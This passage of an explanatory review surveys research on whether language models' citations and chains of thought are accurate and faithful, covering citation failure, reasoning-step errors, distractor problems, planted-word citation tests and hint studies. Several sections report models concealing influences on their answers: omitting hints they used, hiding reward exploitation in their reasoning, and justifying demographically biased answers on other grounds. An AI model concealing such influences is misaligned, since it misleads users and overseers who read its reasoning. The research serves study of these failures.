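A citation can also fail when the answer is right and the evidence is in the model's input. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this citation failure, and distinguish it from response failure, where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it. In one of their examples, a user asks when there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A complete answer cites both the document that says the capital is Kinshasa and the one that reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004.

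Researchers gave 18 models questions with about 20 short documents each. Because they knew in advance which documents contained the evidence, they didn't need a language model to judge the citations. When a single document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it almost every time they answered correctly, and GPT-5.2 always did. When a question required a chain of facts from two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited only 87.0 percent of the evidence even when its answer was right, and smaller models often cited much less.

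So modern models can point to the right document when the task is simple. The much higher failure rates on the open web must have other causes, such as longer pages, claims that combine several sources, and details the model adds from memory. Strict judging must also account for some of the failures.

Buchmann and Gurevych also compared citing while writing with finding sources afterwards. Given the question and the correct answer, a search program that matches words found the right document 98.5 percent of the time when the answer appeared in the document. It found only 68.3 percent when the answer was "yes" or "no", which gave it little to match. A program that searches by meaning found the right document every time for yes-or-no questions, but only 70.4 percent of the evidence for chains of facts. Combining these approaches with the model's own citations worked better than using the model's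 citations alone. Saxena and colleagues compared the two practices more broadly in 2025. Onweller and colleagues summarise the result as a consistent trade-off between how many claims receive a citation and how often the citation is correct.

### Are models worse than human authors?

In medical journals, about 8 percent of quotations contain a major error. The equivalent levels in CiteTrace (contradicted, misattributed and fabricated) add up to 31.7 percent. These figures do not show that the models were four times as bad.

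Seo and colleagues counted each link separately, so a sentence that combines two pages can fail twice even if the pages together support it. They had a language model judge each link from the downloaded page's text, while people judged the medical quotations. The medical audits were stricter in one respect, since many also counted a secondary citation as an error, whereas CiteTrace accepts any page that repeats the claim. The medical quotations came from published articles, most of which had presumably been peer reviewed, and the CiteTrace questions came from subjects that Seo and colleagues chose because bad citations are especially harmful there.

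Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o mini, are unlikely to account for the whole gap. If the true rate were 8 percent, it would have had to reject about a quarter of the good citations to produce 31.7 percent, but it disagreed with the human majority on fewer than a tenth of the test cases. That test would not reveal problems that also affected the annotators, such as missing text or a badly extracted claim. Even so, the models in CiteTrace probably misrepresented their sources more often than medical authors do, though it's impossible to say by how much.

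A fair comparison would have the same people grade both kinds of writing by the same rules, without knowing which was which. It should also include more ordinary human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot about a leaking roof would otherwise have read a web page or a forum post, and none of these audits measured the accuracy of citations in either.

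## Reasoning steps that do not follow from the facts they cite

Each step in a language model's chain of thought makes a claim based on a document in the model's input or on an earlier step. Suppose a model reads the report of the positive trial of zelcorin, which found 40 strokes with the drug and 80 without it. A step in the model's reasoning could go wrong in three ways.

- It misreports the fact: "The trial had 30 strokes on zelcorin."
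- It reports the fact correctly but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow: "There were 40 strokes against 80, so zelcorin halves the risk of dying from a stroke."
- It draws a valid conclusion but cites a fact that does no work: "The trial ran at eleven hospitals and had 40 strokes against 80, so half as many patients had strokes on zelcorin."

A checker can catch the misreported number by comparing the step with the report. To catch the claim about deaths, it has to take the numbers as correct and determine whether the conclusion follows from them. The premise about the hospitals is unnecessary, and only the deletion test would reveal that.

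### Errors in reasoning over documents

Pham and colleagues built GRACE to find the steps where models depart from the supplied text. They took 15,706 questions from four existing collections. Two collections require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two come from logical reasoning exams, including American law and business school admission tests. Ten models answered the questions step by step, with instructions to use only the supplied text and to cite it. They produced about 160,000 chains of thought with more than 640,000 steps.

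A reasoning step counts as faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it, or if it is a valid deduction from that text. To find out how steps fail, the researchers had a language model criticise a sample of them in its own words, and it found fault with more than 30,000. Software sorted most of the criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types of error.

| Group | Error | In the text | In the model's step |
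|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Inability to unite is necessary for influence |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Inference | Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Inference | Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
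| Grounding | Groundedness violation | Nothing about where the director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Grounding | Confusion | The Dutch term is "hogeschool"; Finland has another | Both countries use "hogeschool" |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The period when the Circus Maximus was built | The references don't mention when it was built |

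Repeating the process with a model from a different company produced the same eight types, but in less stable proportions. Reversed reasoning made up 26 percent of the inference errors that the first model found and 13 percent of those that the second found.

The two groups only roughly match the difference between a bad inference and a misreported fact. Sending Berto to Canada misreports a fact, while the claim about Bava's death is a bad inference from the film being Italian and the only Polish embassy in the references being in Rome. The groups match the question collections more closely, since at least 97 percent of the errors in each collection fell into a single group. None of the eight types covers idle premises. The rules also accept support from anywhere in the supplied text, so a step can cite the wrong passage and still pass.

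Three language models then judged whether each step was faithful, and all three agreed on 79 percent of the steps. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose chains of thought on which the models had disagreed. Four trained annotators, working in pairs, labelled all 2,044 steps in 437 of these chains, and a fifth person settled their disputes. Agreement within the pairs was good (kappa 0.82).

The annotators found fault with 44 to 49 percent of the steps on the Wikipedia questions and about 30 percent on the exam questions. These rates are for hard cases, so they don't measure how often ordinary reasoning fails. The differences between models are more informative, though the same selection affects them. The rate ranged from 16 percent of steps for Gemma-4-31B to 58 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

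### Right answers after bad steps

Of the chains with at least one bad step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. The selection of chains may have raised this figure too. If the three judges disagreed mostly about subtle errors, the test set leaves out many blatant ones, which would presumably spoil the answer more often. Some of the right answers also came from luck, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right a quarter of the time.

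Pham and colleagues describe a case in which a model reached the right answer through a step that annotators marked unfaithful. The question was about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The model identified the city as Stockholm from the fact that Bromma, the home of his first club, is a district there. That is true, but the references don't mention it. The annotators' verdict seems harsh, because one reference describes a coach moving from that club to its "Stockholm rival", and most readers would infer that both clubs are in Stockholm.

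In the other case, the model corrected itself. An exam passage stated that selling an item you know to be defective, while telling the buyer it is sound, is fraud. The man accused of fraud in the passage had sold a bicycle while knowing very little about its condition. The model accepted the accusation in its first step. In its second, it pointed out that the man hadn't known of any defect, and it then chose the right answer. This chain gives an overseer little reason to worry, but it still counts towards the 49.5 percent.

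Models could find many of these errors when asked to. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81 out of 100 on F1, which falls when a checker misses bad steps or flags good ones. A list of the error types helped, and without it Gemma-4-31B's score dropped from 77 to 69.

### Rewarding faithful steps

Pham and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models with two versions of a reward. One scored only the final answer, while the other added the share of steps that a checker trained on GRACE judged faithful. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, then judged the results.

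| Model size (parameters) | Steps judged faithful before training | After rewarding answers only | After rewarding answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

Rewarding only the answers improved them but made the reasoning steps slightly worse in two of the three models. Adding a reward for the steps improved both the answers and the steps. On the exam questions, the smallest model's answer score rose from 50.7 to 53.5 with the answer reward alone and to 56.0 with both rewards.

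The gain in faithfulness is large only for the smallest model, and some of it may not be real. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three judges whose labels trained the checker, so the models may partly have learned to suit that judge. A Gemma model gave similar results, but another Gemma model was also one of the three judges. A model could also raise its score by adding accurate restatements of the text. A response with three sound steps and one bad one scores 0.75, and adding four restatements raises the score to 0.875 without fixing the bad step.

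### Checking steps with a logic solver

People's written reasoning has gaps too. P-FOLIO is a collection of logic problems with human-written proofs, and researchers can use it as a standard for judging models' reasoning. Each step of a proof lists the premises or earlier steps it relies on. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) tested whether the listed premises entail the step.

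One problem concerns a computer monitor called LG34. Its premises include these:

- LG34 is one of the monitors in the lab.
- All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices.
- Any monitor that is cheaper than its original price has a resolution of 1080p.

The task is to decide whether LG34 lacks a resolution of 1080p. The human proof has two steps. First, LG34 is in the lab, so it is cheaper than its original price. Second, because it is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p. The statement that LG34 lacks this resolution is therefore false.

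The dataset supplies the premises both in English and as formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The proof steps exist only in English, so Ansari and Liza used OpenAI's o3-mini model to translate them into formulas. They told it not to correct any errors, since a corrected translation would hide the mistake they were looking for. The model translated the first step as "Discounted(LG34)".

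They then used Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To test a step, they gave it the cited premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion. For the first step about LG34, these were:

- LG34 is a lab monitor.
- Every lab monitor is discounted.
- LG34 is not discounted.

No possible situation makes all three statements true. The set is therefore unsatisfiable, which means the cited premises entail the step. If the proof had cited only the rule that every lab monitor is discounted, the step would not have followed, because LG34 might have been a monitor somewhere else. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, a principle called explosion, so the researchers first tested each set of premises on its own for contradictions.

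Of 386 proofs, 202 (52.3 percent) passed every check. Z3 tested 1,305 individual steps and rejected 230. When Ansari and Liza retested those 230 with all of the problem's original premises, 191 passed. Most of the rejected steps therefore had conclusions that followed from the original premises, but cited too few premises or the wrong ones. For example, one proof concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had belonged to both, but not the premise that he was a German politician.

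The researchers examined the other 39 steps by hand. They blamed the human author for 21, the translation for 11 and the dataset's own formulas for 7. In one of the 21, the premise was that a Harry Styles song is not *both* classical music that Max listens to *and* from the 12th century. The author concluded that it was neither. The song isn't from the 12th century, but this is another case where the cited source doesn't support a true statement.

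The reasoning was clearly bad in about 1.6 percent of the tested steps, and the cited premises were inadequate in about 15 percent. In a puzzle with half a dozen premises, a missing citation does little harm because the reader can see the missing premise a few lines up. In a long report, finding that premise could take hours. GRACE's rules would have passed all 191 of these steps, since they accept support from anywhere in the text. If Pham and colleagues had checked each step against only the passages it cited, they might have found considerably more failures.

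The solver's verdict on a set of formulas is exact, so the errors come from the formulas. Ansari and Liza reviewed 50 of the steps that had passed and found that 46 had accurate translations. The dataset was less reliable. Of 763 problems with usable formulas and a definite answer, 354 had premises that did not entail the recorded answer, so a model that disagrees with one of those answers may well be right. The researchers excluded these 354 problems.

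This test also can't detect cited premises that a step doesn't need. The monitor problem includes the premise that a company called AOC made some of the lab's monitors, and the step would still have passed if it had cited that premise too. The solver could find unneeded premises by removing one at a time, but the study tested only whether the cited premises were sufficient. The method is also limited to deduction. A positive trial doesn't entail that zelcorin works, so the solver would reject even a reasonable inference from the trial unless someone added the warrant as a premise.

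### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

A model may try to use an irrelevant fact in its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 58,052 variants of 100 school arithmetic problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each variant. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer that Jessica is 24.

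OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95 percent of the original problems but 72 percent of a sample of variants, each with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every sampled variant for only 6 of the 100 original problems. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy the most, and the size of the number in them had little effect. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the variants to 78 percent, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88 percent.

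Sometimes the model gave a wrong answer without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she needs six bars a year, which cost $48. After the researchers added a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. Its reasoning repeated the sentence about the shampoo, but its calculation did not use the ten months.

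*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a test with distractions that are harder to ignore. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Both models reported the fact about the small kiwis correctly, but the subtraction doesn't follow from it.

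Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 percent in the worst case. Giving the models eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers did not help some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably imitate patterns in their training data rather than reason formally.

That conclusion goes further than the results. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children and some adults worse at solving problems, and those findings are not usually taken to show that people can't reason.

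Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the failure inside a model, Llama-3.3-70B. The original GSM-NoOp problems are not public, so they wrote new ones, each with a control version that had the same numbers in a harmless sentence. Then they took problems the model got right in the control version and wrong in the distracting one. While the model worked on the distracting version, they replaced its internal representation of the problem with the one from the control version.

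The model has 80 layers, which process the text in sequence. A replacement at any layer up to the 22nd fully removed the effect of the distraction, but by the 36th it did almost nothing. Other experiments indicated that the model selects its operations between those two layers. This suggests that it had understood the story and could do the sums, but had already selected a subtraction that the problem didn't call for.

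Qu and Gomes also identified 134 small components in those layers that worked against using the distracting sentence. Doubling their output corrected 51 percent of the failures. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components from other layers corrected 19 percent, so some wrong answers were easy to change even without targeting the components they had identified. On this account, the model follows an orderly procedure with one weak stage, which is hard to reconcile with pure imitation. There may be other weak points, since Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant context also made models' arithmetic less accurate.

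Models trained to reason at length before answering lose less accuracy when a problem contains irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) tested this on Bengali arithmetic problems. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 percentage points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 and wrote about five times as much text. The most accurate model, Qwen 3-8B, is small, and larger models might well lose less.

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The model gave an acceptable answer in all 240 attempts at 48 problems from mathematics teaching. It also gave an answer to 29 percent of the nonsensical problems, in which no answer follows from the facts. The classic example lists the sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. The right response is to point out that every fact in the problem is irrelevant to the question.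 OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, so these results are a poor guide to what current models do, and the results from 2023 and 2024 are an even poorer one.

### Steps that are true but useless

A reasoning step can be true and follow from the facts but still contribute nothing. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) added more than 20,000 such steps, of five kinds, to solutions of school arithmetic problems. One solution, in which ten adults pay $8 each for tickets, for a total of $80, illustrates all five kinds.

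| Kind | Useless step |
|---|---|
| Duplication | The same calculation again |
| Paraphrase | Ten multiplied by eight equals $80 |
| Decomposition | Find the number of adults, find the price, multiply them, state the result |
| Circular reasoning | $80 divided by 10 is $8, and $8 times 10 is $80, so the total is right |
| Irrelevance | The adults spent their money on tickets and not on snacks |

They then ran several programs that score reasoning steps. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, kept 84 percent of the exact duplicates and 90 percent of the irrelevant remarks. A program with a separate score for redundancy kept 78 percent of the duplicates but removed nearly all the irrelevant remarks. Lee and Yu call this a blind spot, but most of these programs were meant to find false steps, and the duplicates and irrelevant remarks are true. The result matters when someone treats a high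 score as a sign that every step was needed.

Their own method flags a step if it resembles the previous one, strays from the question, uses many words for little information or barely changes the meaning of the text so far. Another model then deletes or condenses the flagged steps. On three sets of questions, this shortened the reasoning by 31 to 53 percent and changed the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. However, the method also flagged about half of the original steps written by people, nearly all for condensing rather than deletion.

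Some steps that look useless actually help. When Lee and Yu deleted repetitive, off-topic and wordy steps from solutions to arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 82.0 to 84.5 percent. When they also deleted steps that barely changed the meaning, accuracy fell to 76.7 percent. Restating a total, for example, may help a model keep track of its place in the solution, even though it adds nothing to the argument.

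The idle-premise test gives different results depending on whether one asks what follows logically or what a model can work out. In the compression experiments, a model could still recover the answer 67 percent of the time after the researchers had deleted half of the reasoning steps at random, so it must often have filled the gaps itself. A model's ability to recover the answer without a step is therefore only weak evidence that the argument didn't need that step.

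## Whether the cited evidence is what produced the answer

A language model that names the capital of Germany may have taken the answer from a document it just retrieved, or it may have learned the answer in training. If it cites the document, the reader sees the same sentence and link either way. Causal reliance means that the cited source or stated reason influenced the output. It is independent of support, so a citation can have either one without the other.

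The question about Germany comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the earlier paper that introduced post-rationalisation. The model answers "Berlin" in every cell of this table.

| | The document influenced the answer | The document did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the claim** | The model reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites that document | The model answers from memory and cites the same document because it agrees |
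| **The document does not support the claim** | The model reads that Bonn is no longer the capital, works out the rest from memory, and cites the document about Bonn | The model answers from memory and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin" |

Wallat and colleagues call only the top left cell faithful. An entailment checker would pass both cells in the top row, because it compares the claim with the document and has no information about how the model produced the claim.

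### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text should not change what a model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 questions from real users that could be answered from Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five short Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations attached to particular phrases.

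The researchers then took a cited phrase, typically about four words or pieces of words long, and added it to a document that the model had not cited for it. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and had the model answer again. The model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two it had cited before. They counted it as post-rationalisation whenever the model cited the altered document for the same phrase.

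| Altered document | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure how often ordinary citations do. The figure comes from tests with one kind of altered document. The model repeated the phrase in 476 of the 702 cases of that kind, and it cited the altered document in 273 of those 476. Those 273 citations are 57 percent of the cases where it repeated the phrase and 39 percent of all 702.

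The altered documents may also have looked like real evidence. A passage about the *Rocky* films that ends in "Carl Weathers" hints at the answer, which could be why the model cited relevant documents so much more often than unrelated ones. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document in each of the 273 cases, and the phrase reappeared in 57. When they gave it the documents it had originally cited, the phrase reappeared in 111. They concluded that most altered documents did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the check is noisy because even the original sources produced the phrase less than half the time.

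A bigger problem is that the test changes only the citation, not the answer. It shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but the model may have taken the answer from a genuine source and then used matching words to choose what to cite. Testing whether it answered from memory would require changing the information in the cited document and checking whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues left that for later work because they thought it required a better understanding of the model's internals. Removing the document can mislead, as with overlapping premises, because a model that has the answer both in memory and in the document will give the same answer without the document.

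Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman episode that had not mentioned him, the model cited that summary instead.

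On questions from the collection that Wallat and colleagues had used, 14.0 percent of citations moved, compared with 14.8, 9.1 and 2.9 percent on three other collections. The stricter format and the inclusion of cases in which the phrase did not reappear probably each explain part of the gap from 57 percent. Khan and Bhuyan concede that in some of these cases the model may have been following instructions rather than citing unfaithfully, since they had told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage now contained the words.

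They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better at resisting the planted words, and one was slightly worse on one collection. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a smaller improvement.

### How one model decides to cite

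Another way to study citations is to look inside the model as it writes one. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. After an answer such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model could open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this shifted the model towards the bracket or the full stop.

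The process seems to start with a matching name. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carries over to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal values at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Corrupting one of them removed more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but none could produce a citation by itself. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

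When van Dort and Heuss amplified the important components by 20 percent, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed almost the same. They suggest that a shallow process can produce the citation in parallel with the answer. However, they did not trace how the model arrives at the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

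The unrelated documents were also about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda's lakes would have been a harder test, because it names the country but not the capital. The experiment also used one small model, usually with a single document.

### Chains of thought that the answer does not depend on

A model's stated reasoning can also differ from what produced its answer, even if every step follows from the documents. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* distinguishes two problems. In "biased reasoning", the chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer. In "ignored reasoning", the chain of thought has little effect on the answer.

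Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what caused its answer. They wrote prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these prompts changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention their influence. Turpin and colleagues also found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them on other grounds.

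Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied the second problem in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's chains of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

In one algebra problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The answer clearly depended on the written reasoning in this case.

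How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly by task. On algebra problems, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The model already got 82 to 96 percent of those science questions right without any reasoning, compared with 28 percent of the algebra problems. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could answer more questions without it.

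Reasoning may be honest even when the answer survives these edits, just as someone who already knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can write out an honest derivation. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and say only that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can be unfaithful in more ways.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied biased reasoning again, this time in models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 percent of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning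 mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and in 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. It acknowledged the hint much more often when the hint was a stolen answer key (79.4 percent) than when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5 percent).

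These rates depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, and Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit. Across all the models, one automatic judge classified 69.7 percent of cases as acknowledging the hint, while a method that searched for keywords first classified 82.6 percent of the same cases that way.

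Some of the switches may also have been chance. When Young only reordered the options, without suggesting an answer, models switched to the target answer in about 3 percent of runs. With the hint about an earlier conversation, they switched in about 11 percent. If a similar 3 percent would have switched without the hint, there was no influence to acknowledge in those runs, and excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint from 35.5 percent to about 50 percent.

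A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn of the hint. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) reports that 11.8 percent of responses that followed a hint mentioned it in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

### Two newer measures

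Hint tests look for one undisclosed influence at a time. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested the written reasoning itself, using 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. They started a model's chain of thought with a flawed argument for a conclusion it had not reached by itself, then let it continue. To count as faithful, a model had to meet these conditions:

- Its reasoning and answer agreed in the original response, or it explained any change of mind.
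- The same was true after the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

Twelve models failed in 49.7 percent of cases, mostly on the second condition. For example, a model's reasoning would accept the flawed argument, but its answer would correct the mistake with no mention of it. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often the reasoning had no influence.

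The third condition also seems too strict. A model fails it if it openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most users would want a model to handle the error this way.

The faithful share ranged from 26 percent for Magistral-Small to 73 percent for Qwen3-32B. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant connection between faithfulness and accuracy. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning (training with rewards) after ordinary training on examples lowered the faithful share, from 60 to 46 percent in one and from 61 to 51 percent in the other.

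Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a measure that covers every reasoning step. A language model first identifies the earlier steps that each step needs. The researchers then calculate how much the original model's predictions for a step change when they hide parts of the preceding reasoning. D₂ is the dependence that the needed steps account for, and D₁ is the further dependence on the rest of the preceding reasoning. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of dependence that the needed steps don't account for. A separate inefficiency score is the share of all dependence that belongs to steps that never lead to the answer.

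For one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, unfaithfulness was 18 and 20 percent on two sets of mathematics problems and 26 percent on questions that require linking several facts. Inefficiency was 36, 31 and 55 percent, in the same order. As a check, Liu and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. On the first set of mathematics problems, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was right.

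The unfaithfulness score divides up the model's dependence on its earlier steps but leaves out its dependence on the question and on what it learned in training. If the model's answer was already settled before it wrote the chain of thought, the answer would depend little on those steps, and the score could still be low. Lanham and colleagues' test, which cuts the chain short, would detect this better.

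### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers who study knowledge make a similar distinction about people. Suppose two jurors hear the same conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty. The evidence convinces one juror, but the other believes he is guilty because she dislikes his face. Both *have* a good reason for the belief, which philosophers call propositional justification. Only the first juror believes it *for* that reason, which they call doxastic justification. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it.

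On the simplest causal account, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer offered a counterexample. A lawyer becomes convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent of a murder, then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves it. His faith in the cards still sustains the belief, but Lehrer held that he knows his client is innocent because he understands the proof. Defenders of the causal account deny that he knows this.

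A model that answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees with its answer is somewhat like Lehrer's lawyer. (The comparison doesn't require models to have beliefs, only that something causes their output.) But even on Lehrer's view, the lawyer has to see that the evidence proves his client innocent. A model that cites a passage about Nixon because it contains "Carl Weathers" has not checked whether the passage supports its answer.

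### Does the cause matter to the reader?

A reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany may reasonably not care whether the cited document led the model to its answer. If the document is reliable and gives the capital as Berlin, she has good reason to believe the answer. Mathematicians likewise accept a valid proof without asking how its author thought of it.

This is a good objection, but it assumes that the reader opens the source. Many people will instead take a citation as a sign that the model consulted the source, and trust the answer accordingly. If the model answered from memory, the citation may not make the answer any more reliable.

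Even a reader who opens the source can be misled about the rest of the evidence. Suppose a model learned in training that zelcorin halves the risk of stroke, and its search returns three trials, one positive, one modest and one adverse. If it selects a document that matches what it learned, it will cite the positive trial. That trial supports the claim, but the reader won't know that the model left out the other two.

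Whether a model used the source it cites matters most when people rely on its citations to predict how it will behave on other inputs. Suppose a hospital gives two models its treatment guidelines and asks each of them 100 questions. Both answer every question correctly and cite the right page, but one takes its answers from the guidelines, while the other produces them from what it learned in training and adds the citations afterwards. Checking whether the cited pages support the answers would not reveal this difference. If the hospital then revises the pages behind 20 of the answers and asks the questions again, the first model gives the new advice, while the second gives 20 outdated answers.

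A model's stated reasons raise the same issue, including for people who oversee models by reading their reasoning. If a model recommends rejecting a loan application and gives low income as the reason, a higher income should change the recommendation. But it may not if the model was really responding to the applicant's ethnic group.

Evidence that a model's answers depend on the sources it cites for one kind of question may not apply to another kind, since the same Qwen model moved 14.8 percent of its citations on one collection and 2.9 percent on another. The hospital would learn more by changing some pages of its own guidelines in a test copy and checking whether the answers change with them.

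## How automatic entailment checkers work and how accurate they are

Seo and colleagues used a language model to grade the 761,495 citation pairs in CiteTrace because there were too many for people to grade easily. Most large counts of unsupported citations come from an entailment checker, so their accuracy depends on the checker's.

A typical check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and note which source each one cites.
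2. Fetch the source.
3. Choose the passages to compare with the claim.
4. Score each pair of claim and passage.
5. Apply a threshold that turns the score into a verdict.

### What goes wrong at each step

Splitting an answer into claims can be difficult. If an answer reads "Zelcorin halves the risk of stroke. It also lowers blood pressure" and has one link at the end, the program has to decide whether the link covers both sentences and replace "it" with the name of the drug. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had 15 researchers assess 80 claims that a language model had picked out of AI-written reports. The researchers often found the claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. They agreed with the model 69 percent of the time about whether a claim was fully supported, and 75 percent of the time excluding Elicit's claims.

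The checker also needs the right text but often gets only part of it. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the language model GPT-4o on sentences from computer science papers, paired with the works they cited. The model never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16 to 17 percent of the correct ones when given abstracts and 36 to 38 percent when given the full text.

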